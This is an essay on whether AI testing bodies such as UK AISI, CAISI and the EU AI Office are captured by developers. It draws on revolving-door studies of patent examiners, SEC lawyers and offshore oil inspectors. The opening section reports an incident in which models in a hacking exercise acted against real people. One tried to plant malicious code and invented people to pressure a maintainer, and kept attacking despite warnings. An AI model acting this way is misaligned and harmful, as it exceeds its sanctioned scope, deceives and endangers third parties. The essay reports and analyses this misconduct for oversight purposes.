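The institute was much blunter in August 2026. It had run a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In ten runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

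The institute published its report, naming both models, a week after discovering the problem. The report has caveats that help Anthropic. For example, it notes that the public can't buy the models in the form tested, and that the model may have treated the scenario as fictional. But the institute also blamed itself for leaving the internet connection open and having no live monitoring built for the test.

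The follow-up by Järviniemi and colleagues made it harder to excuse Mythos 5's attack as a mistake about who was part of the exercise. They recreated the attack in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its own work, suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

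Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than any other model in the study. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did better, but the researchers warned that it may have partly suspected it was in an alignment test. Testers who wanted to please Anthropic could have reported the improvement without the warning.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside the institute's follow-up. Anthropic agreed on the basic facts, including that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. UK AISI also gave the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. Giving a third party the same evidence makes it harder for either side to soften the account.

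This is good evidence that UK AISI will publish a serious finding about a company it depends on, but weak evidence about how it treats ordinary findings. This finding was unusually severe, and the institute could hardly have hidden it because it had to warn both GitHub, the website where the attack took place, and the people the model had contacted. The institute's handling of a weakness known only to the testers and the developer would be a much better test of its independence.

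### The refusals of September 2026

About five weeks after the incident report, news broke that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The timing looks like retaliation. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

The rest of the evidence points to the US government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request covered OpenAI even though its model had committed only two of the 19 actions. On 22 September the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6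 Luna, and Kelly reported that the institute would not get to test them.

Later events also fit this explanation. The US government dropped its request in October, and the follow-up study includes results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full chain of thought for every model they analysed, including those from OpenAI, whereas the institute had lacked it for GPT-5. If the developers had wanted to punish UK AISI for its report, they would hardly have let it see so much of their models' reasoning soon afterwards.

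Some doubt remains, because a US official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's unbroken record of testing Anthropic's models, unless earlier American reviews had finished in time. A company might also find such a request convenient. But the reports attribute the request to the White House, and under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a government's decision is industry capture only if industry brought it about.

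The episode still showed UK AISI's staff how quickly they could lose access, which might make them more cautious. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models in future. If that happened, developers could get official endorsement from the US and would lose less by refusing access to the British.

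### American reports on Chinese models

If fear of losing access softens findings, we would expect testers to be blunter about developers of open-weight models, who can't withdraw access. The US centre's published work seems to fit this prediction.

In 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NIST reported that it was "highly censored in Chinese" and that, a month after release, it had a tenth of the downloads an earlier DeepSeek model had at the same age. In 2026 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the leading ones.

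The centre doesn't appear to have published anything as blunt about an American partner. It did publish its joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart. Since then, partners have announced some of the centre's results themselves.

Geopolitics makes most of this comparison unreliable. The Trump administration ordered the 2025 study of DeepSeek, and the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk. Download figures are better evidence of commercial rivalry than of danger. A government that wanted to promote American products would have published the same reports even if its testers had guaranteed access to every American model.

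A bad result also means something different for each group. The Chinese models did badly because they were less capable, whereas an American partner would be more embarrassed by a finding that its model was dangerously capable and had weak safeguards. Comparing the tone of the reports therefore can't show how the centre treats equally unwelcome findings.

The two governments' results provide a partial check on American bias. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed another Moonshot model, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that it performed significantly below the newest leading models. Britain is an American ally, but its institute had less reason to disparage a Chinese product. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, British researchers found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, slightly smaller than the American estimate of eight.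 The American estimate covers a wider range of abilities, so the difference doesn't show bias.

A fairer comparison would be between companies from the same country. An American company with closed models can withdraw testers' access, whereas one that publishes all its models' weights can't. If the centre wrote equally bluntly about both, fear of losing access probably wouldn't be influencing its reports.

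### A body that can compel access

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and doesn't depend on developers' goodwill for access. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Evaluations can extend to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

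The Commission can go further. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

So far the Office seems to have used only the mildest of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. These covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in which their AI agents had got into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the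 first test of the rules.

The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In the same position, UK AISI could only have asked the companies again. The requests covered external evaluation, among other things, so a developer that dropped its outside testers might have to explain why to the Office. But lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act applies to the incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

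Four months of requests for information can't show whether legal power leads to blunter findings. UK AISI, which has no such power, produced a damaging report on two developers within a week. Legal power also can't fully replace cooperation. A company that has to give testers access to its model can still be slow to explain why a test went wrong, and outsiders may struggle to tell reluctance from real difficulty.

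The EU AI Office is still building its own expertise. Its scientific panel of 60 independent experts had only recently met for the first time when the European Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access is necessary but not enough, because companies don't have to disclose some of their decisions, such as when to stop testing.

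### The records that would settle the question

Published reports can't reveal what testers left out. To find out whether dependence softens findings, an independent reviewer would need a log of every evaluation, including:

- the access that the testers asked for, what they got and when;
- the result they had said in advance would alarm them, and the raw scores;
- every draft, with the changes the developer requested, its reasons and the testers' response;
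- the dates when testing ended, the developer received the draft and the report came out;
- the access that the developer gave for its next model.

A testing body could publish a list of the changes it made after a developer read the draft, without revealing trade secrets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar dated change log. In an entry made six days after publication, OpenAI recorded that it had expanded its account of the tests' limitations, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't prove a model reliable.

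The reviewer could then measure softening by having independent graders score the severity of drafts and final reports out of ten, without knowing which is which. Suppose scores for reports on open-weight models fall from 6.0 to 5.5 after the developers comment, because some of the comments correct real mistakes, while scores for reports on closed models fall from 6.0 to 4.5. If the models come from the same country and the drafts contained similar mistakes, the extra one-point drop for closed models is a reasonable estimate of how much the need for access softened the reports.

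The access records would show whether developers punish harsh reports. If testers get equal time with the next model, and an equally full version of it, after harsh and mild reports, developers probably wouldn't carry out a threat to restrict access. But testers who fear losing access may write mild drafts from the start, leaving developers nothing to punish. Comparing drafts with raw scores would reveal some of this softening. The log should also list the tests that staff proposed but the institute never ran, and why.

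## Does hiring from the AI industry bias the testers?

A testing body with guaranteed access would still need people who can test AI models, and many of those people have worked for a developer or could get a job at one. This revolving door could affect testing in four ways, two of which would improve it, though critics often treat it as a single problem.

Officials may go easy on companies they hope to work for. The economic theory predicts this, since a future job is one of the rewards a firm can offer in Laffont and Tirole's model. People who used to work for a company may also favour their old colleagues, as Kwak's theory predicts, even if they never want to go back. But an official who wants a better-paid job may try to impress employers by being tough, because finding problems shows skill. People from industry may also be better testers, because they know how developers build models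 and where models tend to fail.

Good records would help to tell these apart:

| Claim | Theory behind it | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Officials go easy on future employers | Economic capture | Staff who later leave are lenient towards companies that might hire them, mostly when those companies are hiring |
| Former employees favour old colleagues | Cultural capture | Staff are lenient towards their last employer from the start, whatever the job market |
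| Officials show off their skill by being tough | Career incentives that reward skill | Staff who later get industry jobs are tougher than those who stay |
| Industry expertise improves testing | Public interest theory, where knowledge is scarce | Former industry staff find more real flaws in every company's models, including their old employer's |

The same person can fit several rows. A scientist who used to work for a developer might find more flaws in every company's models than her colleagues do, and still describe her former employer's flaws more gently.

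### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The best evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide which inventions deserve a patent, and they deal mostly with inventors' law firms, which also hire examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000.

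In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within a technical field, so examiners couldn't have produced this result by picking easy cases from firms they liked.

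The harder problem is that an examiner might want to join a firm because its work is good. Tabakovic and Wollmann set this out in a short equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is how generously an examiner treats a firm and x is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms together are what she thinks the firm deserves, and η is the part of this that may also make her want to work there. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. But if a firm files excellent applications, η is high, so she grants it more patents and also wants to work there. Her decisions would then favour her future employer even if θ were zero.

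To deal with this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at location and the job market, which affect where an examiner wants to work but not what an application deserves. Examiners who left also granted more patents to firms in the same postal area as their future employer, although those firms never hired them. They were more generous to firms near the college where they had studied, while examiners who stayed at the patent office were not. Law firms hired about three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad years such as 2009, and the favouritism was greater when firms were hiring.

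The favoured patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners had lowered their standards.

Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or just a social norm against annoying people one might work with, would produce the same pattern without a secret deal. They don't recommend banning such moves, because a ban could put talented people off joining, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder even if it biases them.

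### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) points the other way. The study traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms. If those who left had been going easy on the other side, their cases should have had milder outcomes.

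The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. In cases involving damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won more money than their colleagues. The two groups did not differ on the other two measures.

The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of this specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive. These firms had the most use for someone who understood SEC enforcement, so the result fits the idea that lawyers were developing and demonstrating their skill. The best lawyers may instead have been both tougher and more employable, but the result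 held when the researchers tried to control for ability. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the public, since the SEC got tougher enforcement either way.

On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers enforcement only after the SEC has filed a case, so it would miss any lawyer who dropped an investigation earlier as a favour to a future employer. The SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still called the research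 on the SEC inconclusive.

### How both findings can be right

The SEC study mainly compares lawyers with each other, whereas the patent study can compare an examiner's treatment of one firm with her treatment of the rest. In an invented example, the average SEC lawyer collects $10 million a case. An ambitious colleague collects $13 million in each of nine cases but only $9 million in the tenth, where the firm she hopes to join is defending. Her average is $12.6 million, so she looks tough compared with other lawyers even though she favoured her future employer.

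Studies of bank examiners may miss capture in the same way. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies, by David Lucca, Amit Seru, Francesco Trebbi and others, compared states or periods and tended not to find capture. An examiner who is lenient towards one bank out of twenty would hardly change a state's average.

The employers' interests also differed. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC loses nothing when a future recruit wins a large penalty from another firm's client, whereas a patent firm benefits directly when an examiner grants its application. AI testers are closer to the patent examiners, because the company that may hire them is often the one whose model they are testing. But developers also employ people to find flaws in their own models, so a tester who finds a serious flaw has shown them the skill they want.

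Both effects appear at credit rating agencies, whose analysts judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite two studies in which analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined. In one, the ratings were modestly higher, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The other, by Elisabeth Kempf, found roughly the same favouritism, but the analysts who moved were also more accurate overall.

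### Inspectors who grew up with oil workers

The prospect of a future job in the industry can't explain a bias that began in childhood. The Minerals Management Service inspected offshore oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico until 2010, and many inspectors at its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had worked on the same platforms. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), a report by the Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General, quotes the office's manager as telling investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." He said that some inspectors had known industry workers since childhood and still hunted and fished with them.

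The investigators found that accepting gifts had been common there until 2007, when the agency fired a supervisor in New Orleans for it. In one case, two inspectors flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane with a manager from an oil production company. An inspector also inspected a company's platforms four times in 2008 while negotiating a job there, which he later took.

The most revealing evidence is an inspector's emailed reply to an oil company employee who had asked whether he ever took bribes. He wrote that he accepted gifts, but only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He later told investigators that he had never taken a gift in return for neglecting his duties. That may well be true, but if he meant what he wrote in the email, friendship was enough to stop him reporting a violation, and the gifts made no difference. This is much closer to Kwak's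 theory than to Stigler's.

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) traces the offshore drilling regulator's preference for drilling largely to Congress, presidents and voters. Carrigan disagrees with the many people who, after the Deepwater Horizon spill in April 2010, concluded that capture had caused the agency's failure, though he doesn't deny the misconduct or insist that the agency did its job well.

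Carrigan cites a 1995 law that excused companies from some payments to the government if they drilled in deep water, and a 2006 law that required the agency to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. In *Reform in Real Time*, he also counts the congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified. Offshore regulation was a substantial topic at 22 of them from 1982 to 1995, but at only one in the 14 years before the spill. Public opinion also shifted. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Americans said by almost four to one that protecting the environment mattered more than economic growth, but by early 2010 growth was ahead by 15 percentage points.

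Carrigan also defends the agency for relaxing its inspections of the large oil companies and concentrating on smaller newcomers, which looks like favouritism. An honest regulator may do this because it has fewer doubts about companies it knows well, as in Carpenter's model of product approval.

Carrigan's argument explains national policy well, but Stigler's theory is about politicians, so evidence that Congress wanted more drilling doesn't rule out the industry's influence on Congress. The argument also has little bearing on the email, because no law required inspectors to overlook violations by their friends. The agency's general direction and an inspector's decision on a particular platform can have different causes, and an investigation of one may provide little evidence about the other.

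### When industry has most of the expertise

The agency had a practical reason to hire oil workers. Its director, Elizabeth Birnbaum, said after the spill that schools don't teach people how drilling rigs work, and compared the job to that of a car mechanic, who has to spend time "under the hood".

Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models this problem. In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm that knows far more than anyone else about the effects of different policies. The agency has no independent expertise and can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the subject gets more complex, policy moves closer to what the firm wants.

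An agency that is hostile to the firm doesn't solve the problem. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. For example, an AI developer might build an excellent test for whether its model helps people make weapons. If a testing body then used that test to publish an embarrassing finding, the developer would have less reason to build another. Wallach notes that in McCarty's earlier model a legislature may even prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry.

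McCarty's model assumes that the agency lacks its own source of expertise, which is often a reason to hire from industry. A scientist who leaves a developer brings much of her knowledge with her, and the agency can draw on it until it goes out of date. Moss and Carpenter also point to American medicines regulation as a case where the information that regulation produces has outweighed the difficulties of complexity.

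A biased expert can still inform the public better than an unbiased tester with less expertise. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has ten serious flaws. A tester with no industry experience finds four and reports them all, while a former employee of the developer finds seven. The public would learn of fewer flaws from the former employee only if she suppressed more than three of her seven (43%). If she suppressed one in five, the public would still learn of 5.6 flaws on average.

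But she would report all seven flaws in a rival's equally flawed model, so her old company's model would look safer than the rival's. A testing body can avoid this by having her test the rival's model and assigning someone else to her old company's.

### Careers and conflict rules at the testing bodies

Both bodies have hired senior staff from AI developers, including several of UK AISI's leaders. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, moved the other way, joining Anthropic after she left government. Others have stayed in public service, including Jade Leung at UK AISI and the CAISI officials reported to be moving to the White House.

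A handful of prominent careers can't show bias in either direction. Kelly's move doesn't suggest that she was lenient towards Anthropic, any more than an SEC lawyer's move to a law firm shows that he lost cases on purpose. The British institute's incident report of August 2026 is some evidence against favouritism towards old employers. Leung, who used to work at OpenAI, was the institute's chief technology officer when it reported that an OpenAI model had acted against real targets. But this evidence is weak, because the report was far more damaging to Anthropic.

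Money could matter more in AI testing than it did at the patent office. Leading developers can offer experienced researchers far more than a patent attorney's starting salary. A tester who used to work for a developer may also still own its shares, which gives her a reason to protect the company even if she never works there again.

General civil service rules cover some of these conflicts of interest. Section 208 of the US criminal code bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Federal ethics regulations generally bar new officials from working on specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency makes an exception. Officials who leave government can usually take a job with a company they dealt with, but the law limits how they can lobby their former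 colleagues. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules let the government delay a civil servant's move to a related company or attach conditions to it.

How well these rules protect testing depends on how managers apply them. A small team may have only one person who understands a certain kind of cyber test, and a manager with a week left before launch will be tempted to grant her an exception. CAISI also works with guest researchers, who aren't federal employees, so some of these rules may not apply to them. A testing body could publish how many of its testers own shares in developers, how often staff have recused themselves, how often managers have made exceptions, and where staff go when they leave.

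### One small research community

The patent study is probably the most informative about AI testers, but its method would work badly on them. Patent examiners could be lenient towards some law firms and strict with others because there were many firms in many cities. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a good tester might work for any of them. If testers soften their findings for every possible employer, comparing how they treat different developers will reveal very little.

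As a rough illustration, patent examiners' grant rates in the strictest comparisons were about 8.5 percentage points higher for the firm that later hired them and 5 points higher for other firms in the same postal area. If every firm had been in that area, a researcher comparing the hiring firm with the others would have seen a gap of only about 3.5 points and missed more than half of the favouritism.

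The effects of hiring from industry would also be harder to measure because a testing body might evaluate only a few dozen models in a year, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions to study. But each evaluation involves hundreds of smaller judgements, such as whether a particular answer would have helped an attacker. A testing body could assign these at random to staff with different backgrounds. It could also plant known flaws in practice models and record who finds them and how seriously each person rates them. The ratings should then reveal any leniency towards an old employer, and the number of flaws found should reveal any benefit of experience.

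Career incentives may also affect private and public findings differently. A tester can impress a possible employer by sending it an excellent account of a flaw, then avoid annoying it by describing the flaw mildly in the published report. The SEC lawyers had less chance to do this because court cases are mostly public. AI testers may therefore be more candid with developers than in their published reports, which would help developers fix flaws but leave ministers and customers less well informed.

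The Lake Charles inspectors' friendships with people in the industry they inspected are the closest parallel to AI testers' personal ties to developers. Many AI testers and developers' safety staff belong to the same research community, and may have studied or written papers together before taking their current jobs. After its scandal, the Minerals Management Service promised ethics training and controls such as a two-year waiting period. A waiting period could have dealt with the inspector who was negotiating a job, but not with friendships that dated from childhood. Similarly, a rule that keeps a former Anthropic employee away from Anthropic's models won't affect a tester who has never worked there but whose closest friends do.

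The comparison has limits. A platform inspector could often decide alone whether to write up a violation, and even junior patent examiners had great discretion because their supervisors mostly approved their decisions without much checking. Teams usually carry out AI evaluations and keep detailed records, so colleagues can more easily notice and correct one person's favouritism, though less so if the whole team has the same friends. Researchers also compete and often build their reputations by finding mistakes in each other's work, which gives testers a reason to be strict that the inspectors didn't have.

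On balance, the older studies support hiring from industry more than banning it, provided that testers don't judge models from their old employer or from a company they are talking to about a job. The studies are much less reassuring about testers' friendships with people in the industry, which conflict-of-interest rules rarely cover. A testing body could reduce the risk of bias from these friendships by putting someone from outside the AI research community, such as a bank's security specialist or an aviation safety investigator, on each team that decides how serious a finding is.

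## Who decides what counts as an AI risk?

Before a team can decide how serious a finding is, somebody has to decide what to test. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to keep an issue from coming up at all. Agenda-setting is this kind of influence over which questions officials ask. A developer that can set the agenda doesn't need to soften a report. If testers never check whether a model manipulates lonely people, for instance, they will have no findings on the subject to publish or withhold, even if every test they do run is honest.

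### Flooding and withholding

Companies can also influence officials through the information those officials rely on. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency writes pollution rules. The law requires the agency to consider all the comments it receives but doesn't limit their length. Appeal courts limit the length of written arguments, so lawyers have to work out what matters, but a company writing to an agency can leave that work to the agency's staff. It can also keep sending letters, memos and technical appendices for years.

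The flood also drives out other participants. Public interest groups have to pay somebody to read the material, and they struggle to raise money for a dispute over technical details that donors don't understand. When they drop out, the agency hears mainly from the industry, which can also threaten to sue. Wagner calls this information capture. She thinks it can happen even when officials are determined to resist it or companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't count the unintended kind as capture, because their definition requires intent.

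Wagner counts secrecy as one way to make information harder for others to get or use, and it is probably a bigger problem for AI testers than too much information. A testing body can usually ignore an appendix it doesn't have time to read, but it can't examine training data or internal test results that a developer won't share, and it may not know that they exist.

### From a company's framework to a government test

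Biological weapons are a good example of how a company's way of describing a risk can reach a government test. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stricter safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic based the policy's levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

Anthropic chose help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one risk category, and then had to set a threshold for it. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use one of these weapons.

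Testers test for this with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that stand in for the real ability, because asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unsafe. One benchmark is LAB-Bench, from the non-profit FutureHouse, with questions about laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. The UK and US institutes included biology when they examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the American testers used LAB-Bench. Anthropic used parts of it in its own testing the following year.

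The question got narrower at each step. "Could AI help somebody start an epidemic?" became "Could it help a person with basic training?" and then "How well does it answer questions about lab work?" A model might answer those questions badly and still be dangerous, for example because it keeps helping an amateur through months of failed attempts.

The similarity between the company's framework and the governments' test doesn't prove that one caused the other. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, long before any of these companies existed, and would probably have asked about them anyway. The benchmark also came from outside the company. Anthropic more plausibly influenced the idea that the main thing to measure is how much a model helps people with little training. NIST's draft guidance on uplift could make one way of measuring that help the standard.

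### What experts said in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, draws on 17 expert interviews about industry influence, held in January and February 2024, before the US institute had signed its first agreements with developers. The interviewees came from government, research and civil society, and most were in the United States. The team didn't approach anyone who then worked for a developer.

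Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, more than any other kind of influence. Nine covered information management, mostly companies withholding important information, and seven covered the status of companies and their experts. Only one interviewee mentioned flooding officials with information.

One expert worried that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Another said that companies like to argue about technical details because they have better data, and compared this to arguing with an army about its own statistics. A third said that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an AI race with China. One expert gave an example of companies withholding information, pointing out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

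The figure of 15 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the interviewees saw a table of possible mechanisms before saying which ones mattered. But hardly anyone chose procedural obstruction or information overload, which were also in the table, so the ranking is still informative.

However, Wei and colleagues report that most interviewees didn't think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak believed bank regulators did with banks. The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation was for. They named 14 goals, but only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. So they might have agreed that companies were setting the agenda but disagreed about what was missing from it.

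### What later studies add

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) warns of "enormous potential" for powerful organisations to use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Most of Wei's interviewees feared the opposite, that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. Metcalf argues for caution but doesn't measure how often such capture happens.

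Yew and Judge focus on how companies talk about testing. Developers describe their evaluations as scientific enough to support their own safety promises, but also say the science is too young for detailed laws. Writing about a California AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think government institutes make voluntary testing look more rigorous by taking part in it, which makes binding rules seem less urgent.

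The developers' two claims are compatible, however, because a test can be reliable enough to justify further investigation without being reliable enough to prove wrongdoing. Yew and Judge accept that evaluations may also protect people. Their evidence is mainly about what companies and governments said, and it doesn't show that lawmakers would have passed stricter laws without model testing.

There is better data on what companies tell regulators in public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,664 comments sent to US federal agencies in 40 consultations about AI. Business comments cited fewer sources than those of every other group except individuals, which suggests that companies were not using superior evidence to dominate these consultations. At the same length, comments from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and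 universities had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did.

Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work. They found that 38 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. A few organisations of each type seem to rely heavily on their own evidence.

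The study gives little support to the idea that public comments alone produce information capture, but it doesn't fully test Wagner's theory. Her theory is about excessive length and complexity, whereas the study mainly compares comments of equal length. Tran and colleagues also left out extra attachments and couldn't see whether any comment changed a policy. Most of what testers learn from developers comes through private contact, where universities and campaign groups can't reply.

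Birhane and colleagues studied the arguments that accompany industry influence in 100 news articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. This kind of influence is hard to identify consistently. Two researchers read each article separately, and before they discussed it, their lists of capture mechanisms matched exactly for only 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35.

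### How the mandates changed

When the British government founded its institute in November 2023, it wanted the institute to evaluate models' effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and loss of control. When it renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers therefore shifted the institute's attention from one present-day harm to others.

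Yew and Judge note that the American institute's early projects included "measurement science for AI safety" and guidelines on reducing risks. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name and told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security. The 2026 change to CAISSI seems to have affected the name much more than the work, since the language about demonstrable risks and burdensome foreign regulation dates from 2025.

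Critics disagree about who shaped testing bodies' current agenda. Some blame developers for making the bodies pay too much attention to catastrophes, others blame developers for making them pay too little, and others blame AI safety campaigners.

### Catastrophes and present harms

AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that government interest in existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, brought governments closer to the industry. Its example is the standards that the UK and US institutes adopted from, or developed with, companies such as Scale AI, which sells data and testing to developers. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) fears that safety work could give exploitative AI a "veneer of safety". An AI ethics researcher told Wei that people overlook AI's uses in policing, war and surveillance because attention goes to generated text and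 images.

The British decision on bias fits this complaint. Developers would also rather discuss a disaster that may never happen than a job applicant their model has already treated unfairly, and talk of disaster makes their product sound powerful.

But the attention to catastrophic risk has caused developers considerable trouble. It led to the hacking tests behind UK AISI's incident report of August 2026, and catastrophic risk is the main argument for compulsory testing before release. Testing bodies also have a practical reason to leave some present harms to others. Whether a model discriminates depends partly on how an employer or a bank uses it, which testers can't see before release. Ministers have said existing regulators should deal with AI at the point of use. That division of labour is reasonable if those regulators have the staff and access to do it.

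### Security and competitiveness

Other critics think that industry has used national security and economic rivalry to push safety aside. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight will make a country more secure by helping it dominate AI. One of Wei's interviewees described companies using much the same argument in early 2024. A year later both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The British government announced its change on the same day as an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services.

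The timing is suggestive, but governments can worry about hacking without companies prompting them, and those that do will want tests for it whatever the industry says. Germany, for example, is planning its own AI institute. According to the research organisation LawAI, the institute's scope is still unsettled, but the decision by Germany's National Security Council seems to be mainly about what advanced models mean for cybersecurity.

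Security also hasn't replaced safety to the same extent in both countries. UK AISI still studies loss of control, and in November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister to warn about the kind of risk that the name change was supposed to have pushed aside. The complaint is stronger in the United States, where a focus on "demonstrable" risks could exclude dangers that nobody can demonstrate until more capable models exist. That focus would suit an industry that wanted less scrutiny, but it would also suit a government that simply distrusted speculation.

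### Safety advocates and their funders

Another complaint is that campaigners and charities have too much influence over the agenda. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that attempts to regulate AI risk could end in capture, and casts safety advocates as "Baptists". The term comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they profited. By analogy, sincere campaigners could win rules that happen to protect the largest developers.

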